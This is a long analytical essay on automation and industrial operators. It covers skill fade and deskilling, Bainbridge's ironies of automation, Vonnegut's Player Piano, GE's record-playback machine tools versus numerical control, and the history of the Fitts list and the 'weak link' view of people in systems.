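# The "engineer's paradise" and the ironies of automation: are people the weak link in automated systems?

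## What automation changes in an operator's work

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people once did, including watching a process and correcting it when it drifts. Automatic systems now run refineries and power stations and fly aircraft for long stretches. Most still have an operator, a person responsible for running or supervising the machine or process.

Engineers have often seen operators as the weak link in a mechanised system, the least reliable part, and believed that reducing their role improves the system. This view has influenced how equipment is designed. In Control Global's *Process Automation Through 50 Years in History*, an engineer remembers control panels full of pushbuttons and manual stations, from a time when designers trusted operators more than they trusted automation. Designers now block operators from overriding automatic safety systems.

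Judging whether people are the weak link requires knowing what operators do and how much of that work remains after parts of the job are automated. Chemical plants are a useful example because they automated early and psychologists studied their operators closely.

### Running a process by hand

A photograph from 1887 shows a man at Nobel's explosives factory in Ardeer, sitting in front of a nitroglycerine reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and Martin Pitt explains in *Taking a Look Back at Control* that the man's job was to watch a thermometer and adjust the flow of cooling water. His stool had one leg, so if he dozed off he would fall and wake up.

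Under manual control, an operator holds a temperature steady by reading a thermometer and adjusting a valve. When he moves the valve, the effect appears on the thermometer and guides his next move. Engineers call this feedback.

Feedback usually arrives late, so an operator can easily overcorrect. Suppose the reactor is too warm and the operator opens the cooling valve a little. The thermometer reading does not change at once, so he opens the valve further. Once both adjustments take effect, the reactor is too cold. He then closes the valve too far, and the temperature rises above the target again. This swinging around the target is called hunting, or oscillation.

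Operators control a process more smoothly with practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as they could, and the output moved smoothly and quickly to its new level. With inexperienced operators, it oscillated. This difference in manual skill lies in what control engineers call gain (how far to turn the control for a given error) and timing (when to turn it). An operator who has both right can act without waiting for feedback.

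An operator also needs the cognitive skill to understand the process, diagnose its faults and plan ahead. Much of this depends on knowing what the plant is doing at that moment, and that knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. For example, an operator might learn that a temperature is high because a colleague changed the feed ten minutes ago, and that it should come down without help. Someone who had just walked in would lack this context and interpret the same reading quite differently.

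Manual control had its own hardships, and people who ran processes by hand had their own reasons to want automation. In 1880 William Fisher, an engineer at a waterworks, spent more than 24 hours adjusting valves by hand to keep the water pressure constant during a major fire. Afterwards, as Pitt relates, he invented a governor in which the water itself opened a valve against a spring, and he founded a company to sell it.

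### The same plant after automation

An automatic controller does roughly what the man on the stool did. It measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a set point (the value somebody has chosen for it), and moves a valve according to the difference. The simplest version corrects in proportion to the present error. This often leaves a small error, because a small error produces only a small correction.

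Clesson Mason, who had worked on controls at a petroleum plant before he joined the instrument maker Foxboro, dealt with this problem by observing what he did when he controlled a flow by hand. He then designed a pneumatic circuit to do the same, in effect moving part of the operator's manual skill into the instrument. His device, on sale from 1931, added a correction that keeps growing for as long as any error remains. A third kind of correction, which responds to how fast the quantity is changing, dates from the same year, and by 1940 plants could buy all three in a single controller. Engineers still use the combination, called PID for proportional, integral and derivative.

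According to Pitt, automatic controls doubled the capacity that US oil refineries could get from the same investment between 1930 and 1940. In 1951, a US company designed a refinery for a site in Asia, and the government officials in charge asked it to leave out most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and working valves. The officials were willing to accept lower performance and quality. The designers studied the request and replied that it was impossible because such plants now depended entirely on automatic control. Designers of such plants therefore had little choice left between people and machines, but they could still decide what work to give the people.

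The first computer to control a process went online in 1959 at a Texas Company refinery in Port Arthur, where it adjusted 19 settings every hour and raised the conversion of propylene to gasoline from 80% to 91%. Early process computers changed the set points of existing controllers, so the plant kept working if the computer was off. Later systems controlled the machinery directly. Pitt adds that most major process control systems have contained some form of AI for the past two decades.

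The operator's day in such a plant is very different from that of the man at Ardeer. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes control rooms where the door shuts out the noise of production, the light is low, and people talk softly in front of screens that show pipes, valves and numbers. In one windowless control room at a German nuclear plant, the crew had hung up a poster of the view outside. In steelworks, operators may still look down through a window at the molten metal. In general, the further the control room is from the process, the more its staff have to rely on their displays.

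Operators no longer adjust the valves themselves. In a blast furnace, for example, the operator chooses the temperature, and automatic loops supply the energy needed to reach it. The operator watches the result and changes the set point if necessary. Large chemical plants can have several thousand control loops, according to *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, and nobody could attend to them one by one. An operator may have three or four screens and, in some systems, a thousand detailed displays to call up on them. It is easy to get lost among these displays and lose the overview.

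Most of the work is therefore monitoring an automatic system to notice when it goes wrong. But plants often automate normal running and leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. Software that calculates better settings for the whole plant seldom applies them itself. Control room staff check the results first and then put them into effect. Field operators check whether the sensors are accurate, take samples and, as Control Global's *The Evolution of the Process Control Engineer* points out, still turn big valves. My Next Move's *Chemical Plant & System Operators*, a careers profile of the job today, lists watching instruments and listening for warnings first, followed by moving control settings and testing product quality.

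The operator's goals have not become simpler either. Management wants the process kept close to its set condition, with good yield, little waste and no breakdowns. When something goes wrong, the operator may have to choose between safety and production, because shutting down and restarting are both expensive.

The change in what operators perceive may matter as much as the change in what they do. Shoshana Zuboff interviewed workers at paper mills and other workplaces as computers arrived there. Pulp mill operators who had checked the pulp directly now had to check figures on a screen. The work was cleaner and safer. But *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Zuboff's book, reports that some operators relied on the computer so completely that they missed a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on the screen. Others depended on a machine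 they did not trust. One person compared the job to "driving down the highway with your lights out and someone else pushing the accelerator". We cannot tell from these interviews how common either reaction was, but they do show that operators can lose a source of information even while their instruments improve.

These changes matter most during a takeover, when a person must assume control from an automatic system. Because the parts of a plant depend on one another, one failure quickly pushes other parts out of their normal range, and each sets off its own warning. Kluge writes that in a severe failure at a nuclear plant, 500 warning indicators can change state in the first minute and more than 800 within two. Each may be accurate but mean little by itself. The operator has to find the original fault among them and may have to steer the process by hand at the same time, which takes both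 cognitive and manual skill. Unlike a manual operator, who would already have been in the middle of the task, someone who has been monitoring must first work out what the plant has been doing.

### Skill fade, never-skilling and deskilling

Whether that person still has the necessary skills is a separate question, and discussions of it often conflate several problems. An operator who ran a plant by hand for twenty years and has monitored an automatic one for the last ten may no longer work the valves as well as she once did. This is skill fade, the loss of an ability through lack of use. Her younger colleague, who joined after the controllers were installed, never learned to work the valves by hand. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire an ability because a machine did the work from the start.

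"Deskilling" can mean a fall in the skill that a job demands or in the skill of the people who do it. Bainbridge uses it in the first sense, for jobs that automation has reduced to monitoring. She observes that this is hard on the workers, whose skill was a large part of their status, and that they may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the content of the job no longer justifies.

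Medical writers, who have taken up the subject because of AI, mostly use "deskilling" to describe a change in the person. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) reserves the term for the loss of a capability that a clinician already has, or skill fade. He uses "never-skilling" for the failure to develop a capability and "mis-skilling" for cases where clinicians absorb the machine's errors into their later reasoning. *AI In Dental Education* ties the same terms to career stages, with never-skilling a danger during training and deskilling a danger for experienced practitioners.

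These distinctions affect what a piece of evidence can prove. A study of veterans who get worse after years of monitoring is evidence of skill fade, but we can infer little from it about beginners. A less demanding job does not prove that its holder is less able, since a pilot or plant operator may use a simulator to practise skills the job no longer uses. A job may also demand less of one skill and more of another, and Zuboff thought something like this was happening in the workplaces she studied. As the Los Angeles Times (1988) summarised her view, work guided by physical cues was giving way to "intellective work", in which employees turn data on a screen into useful knowledge.

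The remedies differ too. Practice may restore a skill that has faded. A person who never had the skill needs to learn it from the beginning, perhaps from a teacher who is close to retirement. If the complaint is that the job itself has become empty, refresher training will not resolve it.

### Two objections to designing people out

That last complaint is close to the one in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952). In the novel's America, machines do nearly all the work and most people have nothing useful to do. One of its engineers remarks that without the people, the world would be an "engineer's paradise". Vonnegut's objection is about what people are for, and it would hold even if the machines ran perfectly.

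Bainbridge's objection concerns what happens when an automated system fails. She argues that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not automate, which can be the hardest ones. Automation also takes away the daily practice that would have prepared the operator for those tasks.

Bainbridge's ideas are related to Vonnegut's, but nothing in her paper suggests that she took them from him. Her references are to work in engineering and psychology, and he is not among them. Their objections are also independent. Even if a country found good lives for everyone its factories no longer needed, the one operator left in the control room would still be out of practice when they had to take over. A machine that never failed would fully answer Bainbridge's objection but not Vonnegut's.

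Vonnegut's question is partly about values, so evidence alone will not settle it. The weak-link claim and Bainbridge's reply depend much more on facts, such as whether people are the least reliable part of the systems they work in, whether anyone can monitor a machine that rarely fails, and whether skills fade when machines do the work, and if so, which skills and how fast. If people do turn out to be poor monitors with fading skills, the next question is whether removing them entirely solves the problem or hands the leftover tasks to somebody else.

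## Player Piano and the factory behind it

Vonnegut sets *Player Piano* in Ilium, an invented factory town in upstate New York, about ten years after a world war. While most Americans were away fighting, managers and engineers learned to run the factories with almost no workers, and the workers came home to find their jobs gone. They rioted, and some smashed machines. The government jailed thousands under new laws against sabotage. Now anyone who has no other income and cannot do a job better than a machine must join either the Army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a public works force whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. Paul Proteus, the thirty-five-year-old manager of the Ilium Works, across the river from where these people live, is good at his job but has begun to lose faith in it.

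### The engineers' case

Vonnegut has his engineers make a good case that people are the weak link. In the first chapter, Proteus responds to a warning light by checking on fifty old lathes, machines that cut steel bars into shafts. One loop of magnetic tape controls them all. About thirteen years earlier, Proteus and two other young engineers had asked a foreman to point out his best machinist. They attached recording equipment to the controls of the man's lathe, taped his movements as he made a shaft for a small motor, and took him across the street for a beer. The machinist, Rudy Hertz, did not quite understand the equipment, but he was pleased that they had picked him out of thousands. Proteus can now use the recording from that afternoon to make one shaft or a thousand by feeding the tape to more lathes.

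The lathes are wearing out and spoiling a lot of parts. Even so, Proteus would bet that they waste only a tenth of what they did when people controlled them. Human workers, he tells his secretary, were expensive and "about as reliable as a putty ruler". Their hangovers, debts, family quarrels and happiness all showed up in the product. The reject rate would climb from around the fifth of December until Christmas. It was horrible after the holiday, worse after New Year, and back to normal only in the middle of January. The company had to allow for this in its prices.

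If each worker's bad days came at random, they would partly cancel out across a large factory. Christmas affects all the workers at once, so their errors come at the same time.

Vonnegut invented these numbers, so they aren't evidence of how often real machinists spoiled parts. Proteus's comparison also leaves out that a machinist at a worn lathe could notice the shafts were coming out wrong and adjust his cuts. The tape only repeats the movements Hertz made on a lathe in the condition it was in that day, even if the shafts come out wrong. Some of the waste that Proteus blames on old machinery may come from having nobody at the lathe to allow for its age.

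Other characters argue that the old jobs were not worth keeping. Proteus's secretary thinks it ridiculous that people once stood in one place all day, using their senses and reflexes without really thinking. Proteus remembers that some of the women who watched the cable-braiding machines would still be sitting and staring long after quitting time. His wife, Anita, points out that the displaced men have food, homes and warm clothes, which is all they had when they were swearing at a machine and fighting with the foreman, and nobody in the novel refutes these facts.

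The novel's history of automation comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a speech at the country club, Proteus explains that the First Industrial Revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. He admits to his secretary that Wiener said all this in the 1940s. Wiener also warned in *Cybernetics* (1948) that once the second revolution was complete, the average person might have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and Vonnegut builds Ilium on that warning. When the secretary asks about a third revolution, Proteus supposes that it has already begun, with machines that devalue thinking itself, such as EPICAC, a giant computer that decides how many refrigerators the economy needs. He hopes he will not live to see the final step.

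### Hands with nothing to do

In chapter III Proteus crosses the river to buy whisky and meets Hertz again in a saloon. The old man is now half deaf and toothless, but he holds out his huge hands and declares them as good as ever. In Proteus's honour he puts a nickel into a player piano, which works its own keys from a punched paper roll. Hertz finds the moving keys creepy and says, "You can almost see a ghost sitting there playing his heart out." His description also fits the tape of himself, though he does not notice.

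Hertz says he still has his skill, but he no longer has a job that calls for it. This is deskilling in the sense that work demands less skill, and in the next generation it becomes never-skilling. Another man at the bar tells Proteus about an eighteen-year-old son who can take apart a machine he has never seen and put it back together in ten minutes. Six hundred young people competed for twenty-seven college places, the son did not get one, and the Works hires nobody without a graduate degree. Proteus suggests a repair shop. The man answers that he and all his friends had the same idea when they lost their jobs, and asks how many repair shops Ilium can support.

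The displaced men are competent. In chapter VIII Proteus's old car breaks down near a crew of Reeks and Wrecks, and one of the men finds a leaking gasket in the fuel pump. Proteus assumes a new one will take a week to arrive. The man rips the leather sweatband out of his hat, cuts a gasket from it with a penknife, and has the engine running in about five minutes. He used to be a millwright at the Works, and the five dollars he accepts is the first money he has earned in five years. He asks Proteus for a job, but Proteus pretends to be a grocer.

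That same morning Proteus finds that Bud Calhoun, the engineer who ran the petroleum terminal, is unemployed. Calhoun invented a device that does his job better than he did, for which he gets a five-hundred-dollar prize from the suggestion scheme. The personnel machines promptly abolished his job classification, and seventy-two people, including him, lost their jobs. Everyone can see that Calhoun should be designing machines, but according to his test results he has no aptitude for it.

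In chapter XIV, Proteus has been reading adventure novels and dreaming of a simpler life, and he notices that the heroes' hands have skills. His own have one callus, from holding a pen. He remembers learning mechanical drawing and squash. Apart from that, his hands can grip things like a toothbrush, a doorknob and a steering wheel. He buys an old farm, and when the caretaker tells him that the pump needs new packing, Proteus, the most important engineer in Ilium, has to admit that he does not know how to fit it.

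An engineer who cannot work with his hands would alarm Bainbridge because someone may have to take manual control of the plant. Vonnegut barely considers this possibility. Proteus feels his lack of skill, but it does the Works no harm, and when the old lathes go wrong he plans to scrap them.

### Which machines?

Proteus drifts into the Ghost Shirt Society, a secret group that plans to wreck the automatic factories. Its members drug him and make him their figurehead. One of the leaders, a professor, writes an open letter to the country's engineers and managers, signs it with Proteus's name and posts it while Proteus is asleep.

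The professor's main charge is "lawlessness". He writes that machines replace people wherever that saves money, and that nobody asks the people. He accepts that replacement is not always bad, but objects to doing it "without regard for the wishes of men" or for how it will change their lives. He proposes that men and women go back to work as controllers of machines, and that the country consider how a new technology will affect people's lives before deciding whether to introduce it. Both proposals rest on the belief that people cannot be happy unless they are doing something that makes them feel useful.

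The professor then makes a religious argument. He says there must be virtue in imperfection, frailty and inefficiency, because man has all three and God created man. This argument fails, since the same reasoning would prove that there is virtue in cruelty. But the professor makes an important concession by not denying that people are unreliable. He denies that reliability should settle the matter, and he could say that without bringing God into it.

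The police catch Proteus, and in chapter XXXII the prosecutor quotes the letter at him and accuses him of meaning to destroy machines. Proteus replies that he meant to destroy only some of them. The prosecutor asks, "What machines, Doctor?" Proteus can only say that this "would have to be worked out", and that the first step is for Americans to agree on some limits. This is a poor answer from the head of an armed revolt, though it might do to open a public debate. The professor's letter describes a way of deciding but gives no test to decide by. Asking whether a machine has replaced somebody would not help, because nearly every useful machine has.

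The prosecutor also uses a lie detector, which Proteus is wired to, to show that he is rebelling partly out of hatred for his famous father. Proteus concedes the point. He suspects that most human motives are sordid, even those of good people, and says the prosecutor has only demonstrated what their whole society seems determined to prove, that "we're no good because we're human". Like the argument about Christmas rejects, the prosecutor's argument treats an ordinary human flaw as grounds for disqualification.

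A mob frees Proteus, and the uprising begins before anyone has decided which machines should go. The leaders had meant to capture the factories intact and then put people back in place of the automatic controls, but the crowds destroy everything. Proteus tries to save an automatic bakery because the town will need bread. "Machine, ain't it?" a rioter answers, and they go to smash it. Another man proudly announces that he has blown up the sewage plant.

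### The engineer's paradise

Ed Finnerty says the line about paradise in chapter XXXIV, before dawn on the first night of the revolution. He is an old friend of Proteus's and a brilliant engineer who resigned from a high post in Washington and joined the rebels. The authorities have surrounded the town. Finnerty and Proteus walk through the ruined Works and sit down with a bottle outside the building that held Hertz's lathes. They designed and built many of the machines they have just helped to destroy.

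Proteus and Finnerty talk about the excitement of taping Hertz and agree that no game is more fascinating than "keeping things from staying the way they are". Finnerty complains about "the goddamned people", who are "always getting tangled up in the machinery", and adds, "If it weren't for them, earth would be an engineer's paradise." At Proteus's suggestion, they drink to that. They tell each other that they were good engineers and shake hands.

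Finnerty, who speaks the line, has given up his career to fight the men who run Ilium, though out of context it could pass for their creed. He is laughing at himself, but he also misses the work, which he enjoyed partly because it let him forget about people. Proteus's complaint about putty rulers was that people were bad components, whereas Finnerty thinks they would be in the way even if they never made a mistake.

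By the next morning the leaders have persuaded themselves that the mob was right. They plan to use the coming siege to show how happily people can live with almost no machines. Then they reach the railway station, where a crowd has gathered around a broken vending machine. It sells Orange-O, a drink made with wood pulp and dye that almost nobody in the country could stomach. Bud Calhoun is repairing it with the help of the ruddy-faced man who once cut a gasket out of his hat. The machine fills a cup, and the crowd applauds and queues up for more. Someone complains that the light behind the sign is out, so the two men fix it with wire from the shoeshine machine. Then they move on to the ticket seller. Outside, a boy is looking for a small motor so he can build a gadget that plays the drums.

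Proteus sees that the ruddy-faced man, who was miserable when they first met, is now proud and smiling. The man is doing what he most likes to do with his hands, which Proteus takes to be "replacing men like himself with machines". The leaders drive to the roadblock to surrender. Proteus begins a toast to a better world but stops when he thinks of the people at the station.

This ending makes it hard to blame automation on the engineers alone. The men at the station have suffered more from machines than anyone, yet within a day they start rebuilding them for fun. Vonnegut seems to think that making and mending machines is among the most satisfying things people do. If so, the problem will keep recurring, because people enjoy getting a machine to work, and once it works it can run without them. The professor's plan to weigh each technology before allowing it would have to restrain his own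 supporters as well as the managers.

The people at the station chose to repair a drinks machine, and taste can hardly have been their reason, because the drink was very bad. A defender of the managers could call this a vote for machines and say that nobody has any business stopping the crowd, but these people were not choosing a country without jobs. Many small choices like this one could add up to a result that none of them wanted.

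The ending also shows that Vonnegut's objection depends little on machines failing. Some of his machines do fail. A mouse gnaws through a wire and stops three buildings, and Checker Charley, a machine built to play draughts, loses to Proteus and catches fire because of a loose connection. During the game, a young engineer who understands only the machine's switches keeps making the moves it indicates, even as he loses piece after piece. Bainbridge could have used this scene as an example, but Vonnegut treats it briefly, as comedy. Ilium's machines generally make better goods with less waste than people did, and people are wretched because of it, so more reliable machines would strengthen his complaint.

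### What Vonnegut saw at General Electric

Vonnegut had watched engineers plan such a world while working in public relations for General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, from 1947 to 1950. The journalist David Standish, introducing a 1973 Playboy interview with Vonnegut, writes that the job meant listening to scientists' bright plans for the future, and that *Player Piano* grew out of Vonnegut's reaction to them. Vonnegut told Cargas of the Christian Century that the book was about Schenectady and seemed a fantasy of the future only to critics who had never seen the place. He admired the people he was satirising. CounterPunch's *Kurt Vonnegut* (2019) quotes him on the "wonderfully sane engineers", who could do anything on their own level and yet "didn't seem to do anything brilliant".

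In the Playboy interview Vonnegut traced the novel to an automatic milling machine he saw in 1949. The machine carved metal with a rotating cutter to make rotors for jet engines and gas turbines. Having a machinist cut the blades' complicated curved surfaces was very expensive. The men working on the project expected that little boxes and punched cards would soon run all sorts of machines. Vonnegut thought this made perfect sense and was not vicious, just "too bad for the human beings who got their dignity from their jobs".

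The lathes in the novel instead repeat the recorded movements of a skilled man. GE also had a machine that did this.

### Taping a machinist

Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a history of automatic machine tools first published in 1984, describes how two young GE engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, built the system, called record-playback. They began in 1946, inspired by a Fortune article called "Machines Without Men". First they recorded the turns of a motor on magnetic wire and got the motor to repeat them. Then they adapted an early tape recorder, made for recording songs, to have four channels, so that it could store movement in several directions at once. While a person worked the machine, electrical devices turned its movements into signals on the tape. On playback, the signals drove motors that made the machine repeat those movements. GE demonstrated the system on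 a lathe in 1947, and it was accurate to a thousandth of an inch.

The engineers could also improve on the original performance. They proposed to erase mistakes, cut out the pauses in which the machinist measured the part or looked at the drawing, and record slowly but play back fast. Noble compares this to how technicians touched up recordings for reproducing pianos.

GE's system closely resembles Hertz's tape, and Vonnegut knew about it. Noble cites him on one of its attractions, that nobody would have to spend time training a generation of machinists. In the novel, the engineers pick the best machinist in the shop and buy him a beer, whereas GE's engineers did the machining for the recordings themselves, in a laboratory, although the company employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world. Holmes recalled that they didn't tell the union about the project.

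There were reasons for keeping quiet. In January 1946 a strike over pay had closed every GE plant in the country for the first time, and the workers won a rise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, who then took charge of GE's union relations, reportedly told managers that the employees thought they were "in the driver's seat" and that this must never happen again. The company introduced faster cutting tools and pushed for more output from them. In August 1950 three hundred workers in the Industrial Control Division, where Holmes and Peaslee had built their system, walked out because GE had doubled the production rate without raising their pay.

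### Why numerical control won

GE sold no record-playback systems in those years. The industry instead adopted numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for the US Air Force. With numerical control, nobody has to make the part first. A programmer takes the dimensions from an engineering drawing, works out the path of the cutting tool as a list of numbers, and puts them on a punched tape that the machine follows.

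With record-playback, a machinist in effect writes the program by making a good part at the machine, whereas with numerical control a programmer can write it in an office. But somebody still has to try the programmer's tape on the machine and correct the mistakes.

Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control partly for this reason. His best evidence is what the people involved told him. One machinery engineer had summed up his objection to record-playback as "Do what I say, not what I do". Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, explained that under record-playback the machinist would still control the speed of the machine, the number of cuts and the output. His colleague John Dutcher remembered Bethlehem Steel complaining that its operators had decided to make no more than, say, eight finished rolls a day. GE designed an automatic grinding machine that let managers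 set the number, which Dutcher said record-playback could not have done.

Harry Braverman had made the general argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He held that managers under capitalism try to separate the planning of work from the doing of it. They move knowledge from the shop floor to an office, which lets them hire cheaper workers and control them more easily. In his account, deskilling is a goal managers pursue, not just a side effect of better tools.

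A 1968 survey of automatic machine tools in Britain supports the idea that the method of programming mattered. It was carried out by Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress. According to Noble, Christenson found that machinists had kept control of the work, and their old rates of pay, only where they still programmed the machines by hand or by record-playback. Christenson did not expect this to last, because most firms wanted to move decisions to the planning department. His sample included only six record-playback machines.

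The obvious reply to Noble is that numerical control could make parts that record-playback could not, because a recording can capture only what a machinist is able to do. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts that required a machine to move along or around five axes at once. No machinist can coordinate five movements by hand, but a programmer can calculate them, so numerical control was the better method for these parts, regardless of anyone's views on unions.

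Noble accepts this but thinks that it covers a small part of the trade. By his estimate, machinists could already do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs. For those, record-playback needed no computers or programmers, and John Diebold of the Harvard Business School judged it a very good solution for short production runs. Engineers went on using the same principle for decades to teach movements to industrial robots, so it was hardly a dead end. (A robot that sprays paint can, admittedly, be much less exact than a lathe.)

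Noble also reports weaknesses in record-playback that had nothing to do with control of the workforce. The equipment had about two hundred electronic tubes, which worried factory managers. If the recording came from a machine that traced a template, the errors of recording and playback added up. GE would deal only with the makers of machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted the system never heard of it. Holmes thought many customers were put off because they were never shown a finished product. Meanwhile, numerical control had a very rich customer in the military. Lecture notes on Noble, in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, put the military's spending on development alone at $62 million.

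Numerical control had so much more money behind it than the other method that it might have won even if managers had been on excellent terms with the union. The interviews show convincingly that managers wanted control over machinists and saw numerical control as a way to get it, but they don't show how much this mattered compared with the Air Force's requirements. They also rest largely on memories about thirty years old. Noble was not a neutral observer. He described himself as a scholar, a journalist and an activist, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*, and he wrote that he had intended the book as a contribution to the labour movement.

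The inventors of record-playback also wanted to save on skilled labour, which makes it harder to see the technology as good for machinists. Harry Palmer, Holmes's superior, called it a multiplier for "the few outstanding machinists", and it would have let cheaper operators do the rest. Ilium runs on this technology, and Hertz did not benefit from it. How much work a machinist keeps under record-playback depends on how often the factory needs a new tape. Hertz would be needed every week in a workshop that makes a different part each week, but for only one afternoon in a factory that makes the same shaft for thirteen years.

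### Who lost skill and who gained it

Considerable skill was at stake. Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity* explains that most trained machinists set up and ran a few particular machines and had learned much of what they knew through experience, including where to look or whom to ask when stuck. General machinists could set up and repair any machine tool. Tool and die makers, the most skilled, made the precision tools other workers used in production.

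Numerical control did not take this skill away everywhere. When James Fallows reviewed Noble's book in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner, the president of a computerised tool and die company, wrote in to object. He agreed that aerospace companies had separated the programming from the cutting, but wrote that they owned fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines. Most of the rest were in small job shops, where he saw "the opposite of deskilling". In his view the worker had gone from being a bee to being an architect, an allusion to Marx's remark that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, first builds in the imagination.

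Kuttner's description is plausible, though it comes from a letter to an editor rather than a survey. He also ran a company in this business and had reason to like the machines. In a small shop, the same person may well write the program and cut the metal, and that person now needs geometry and programming as well as a feel for steel.

Fallows admired Noble's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses and deskills people. Noble would have denied saying so, since he writes in his preface that technology "does not necessitate" and that it offers a range of possibilities from which people choose. Kuttner's job shops fit that view rather well. If the same kind of machine splits a trade in two at an aircraft company and enlarges it in a workshop in Ann Arbor, the machine alone cannot explain the difference, because somebody decided how to divide the work. In Norway,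 where the law required employers to collaborate with workers over the new machines, managers could not make that decision by themselves.

Noble notes that most designers on both sides expected an operator with a finished tape to do little more than load and unload the machine, so they made hardly any provision for the operator to step in. But the metal varies from one batch to the next, the temperature changes and tools wear down, and any of these can spoil a part even when the tape is perfect. Someone had to notice these problems, and the designers had planned for that person to be unskilled.

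## The claim that people are the least reliable part

It was not unusual for designers to expect little of operators. Bainbridge writes that a designer may see the operator as "unreliable and inefficient" and therefore want to remove him from the system.

The best argument for this view is that faults are easier to correct in machines than in people. A tired machinist makes a mistake he would not have made after a good night's sleep, so his foreman learns little from it about the next one. A faulty machine usually repeats its mistake, so an engineer can find the cause and fix it in every machine of that model. People have to learn their trade one at a time, and they take much of that knowledge with them when they retire. If machines keep getting more reliable while people stay much the same, people will eventually be the least reliable part of any system that contains both.

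The claim that people are the least reliable part of a system may mean any of three things. The first is that people make more errors than machines at the same task, which we can check by giving the task to both and counting the errors. The second is that human error causes most accidents, which we can check by investigating accidents. The third is that adding a person to a good machine makes the result worse, which we can check by running the machine with and without the person.

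Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. People could make more errors than a machine and still improve its results, if they notice the errors it misses. Drivers could cause nearly all road accidents while making very few errors, because they do nearly all the driving.

### What earlier writers said

Historians of the weak-link claim often start with Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers and redesigned their jobs. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) wrote that "in the future the system must be first". He meant a system of management, not machinery, and was criticizing firms that looked for an exceptional man and then left the methods to him. He immediately added that great men are still needed, and that the first object of a good system is to develop first-class men.

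Taylor's complaint about workers also differs from Proteus's. He thought that most of them deliberately did far less than they could. He timed one energetic man who walked to work at three or four miles an hour and pushed a loaded wheelbarrow at a good pace, but came back with it empty at one mile an hour so as not to do more than his lazy neighbour. Taylor put some of this down to natural laziness, but he blamed most of it on systems of management that gave a man no reason to work harder. He did distrust workers' rules of thumb, which makes him a forerunner of the weak-link claim, but he was not comparing people with machines.

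A different Taylor came closer to this claim. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) cited evidence that operators respond more precisely and consistently when their tasks are simpler. They concluded that a control system works best when the operator need act only as "a simple amplifier", whose output is proportional to its input. Such an operator would only move the control in proportion to the error shown on a display.

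Steering a submarine by hand is much harder than that. The helmsman's control tilts a pair of fins, the fins tilt the boat, and the depth begins to change only after the boat tilts. He has to think ahead and reverse the control before the boat reaches the right depth, or it will repeatedly overshoot, like the overcooled reactor. To spare operators this kind of work, Birmingham and Taylor proposed "unburdening", in which the machinery does the calculation, and "quickening", which changes the display so that the operator sees the effect of each movement at once.

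Later writers often sum up Birmingham and Taylor's view as man being "best when doing least". This leaves out the qualification in their claim about simple tasks, "at least for short periods of activity". It also leaves out the setting, in which the operator has little to work out but moves the control all the time. Somebody who sits in front of an automatic plant for eight hours and touches nothing is also doing very little, but we cannot tell from their evidence how well he will do it.

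Three years earlier, Paul Fitts of Ohio State University and nine fellow psychologists had taken a milder position while advising the US board that planned the future of air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), they asked what people and machines should each do, and drew up a list that engineers still use.

| People appeared to be better at | Machines appeared to be better at |
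|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
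| Reasoning inductively, from many cases to a principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers usually read the Fitts list as a rule for giving each task to whichever does it better, people or machines. On that reading, people are weak at some tasks and strong at others. Fitts and his colleagues limited the comparison to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

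In the pages around the list, the authors favoured machines more strongly. They wrote that machines, though not infallible, could generally carry out specific functions with fewer errors than people, and they recommended that machines should as a rule monitor people, not the other way round. They wanted equipment that would prevent anyone from breaking a basic safety rule, for instance by assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways already worked a little like this: people kept the trains moving, while automatic devices did most of the work of preventing collisions. But automation would not get rid of all human error because, as the authors noted, somebody has to maintain and calibrate the equipment, and a mistake in this work can do as much harm as an operator's mistake.

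Critics have sometimes described the report as cruder than it is. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, traces the notion that people are at best "fallible machines" to Fitts, and also attributes to him a remark that we have perfected our tools but "hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The remark is from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook by Dupin, which the psychologist Morris Viteles quotes in his foreword to the report. Dupin goes on to say that the worker, considered purely as an instrument, would rank above all others because he "observes and corrects himself". The criticism has some basis, because Fitts and his colleagues did compare people with machines one function at a time, but they thought the machine was worse on six of the eleven points.

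### Jordan's objection to the comparison

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) quotes him as accepting that the facts in every version of the list were correct. But he argued that the comparison requires us to describe people and machines in the same terms, such as speed, force and accuracy, which suit machines. Once an engineer can describe a function exactly in such terms, somebody can generally build a machine that performs it better than a person. The comparison therefore always ends with a decision to design "the man out of the system".

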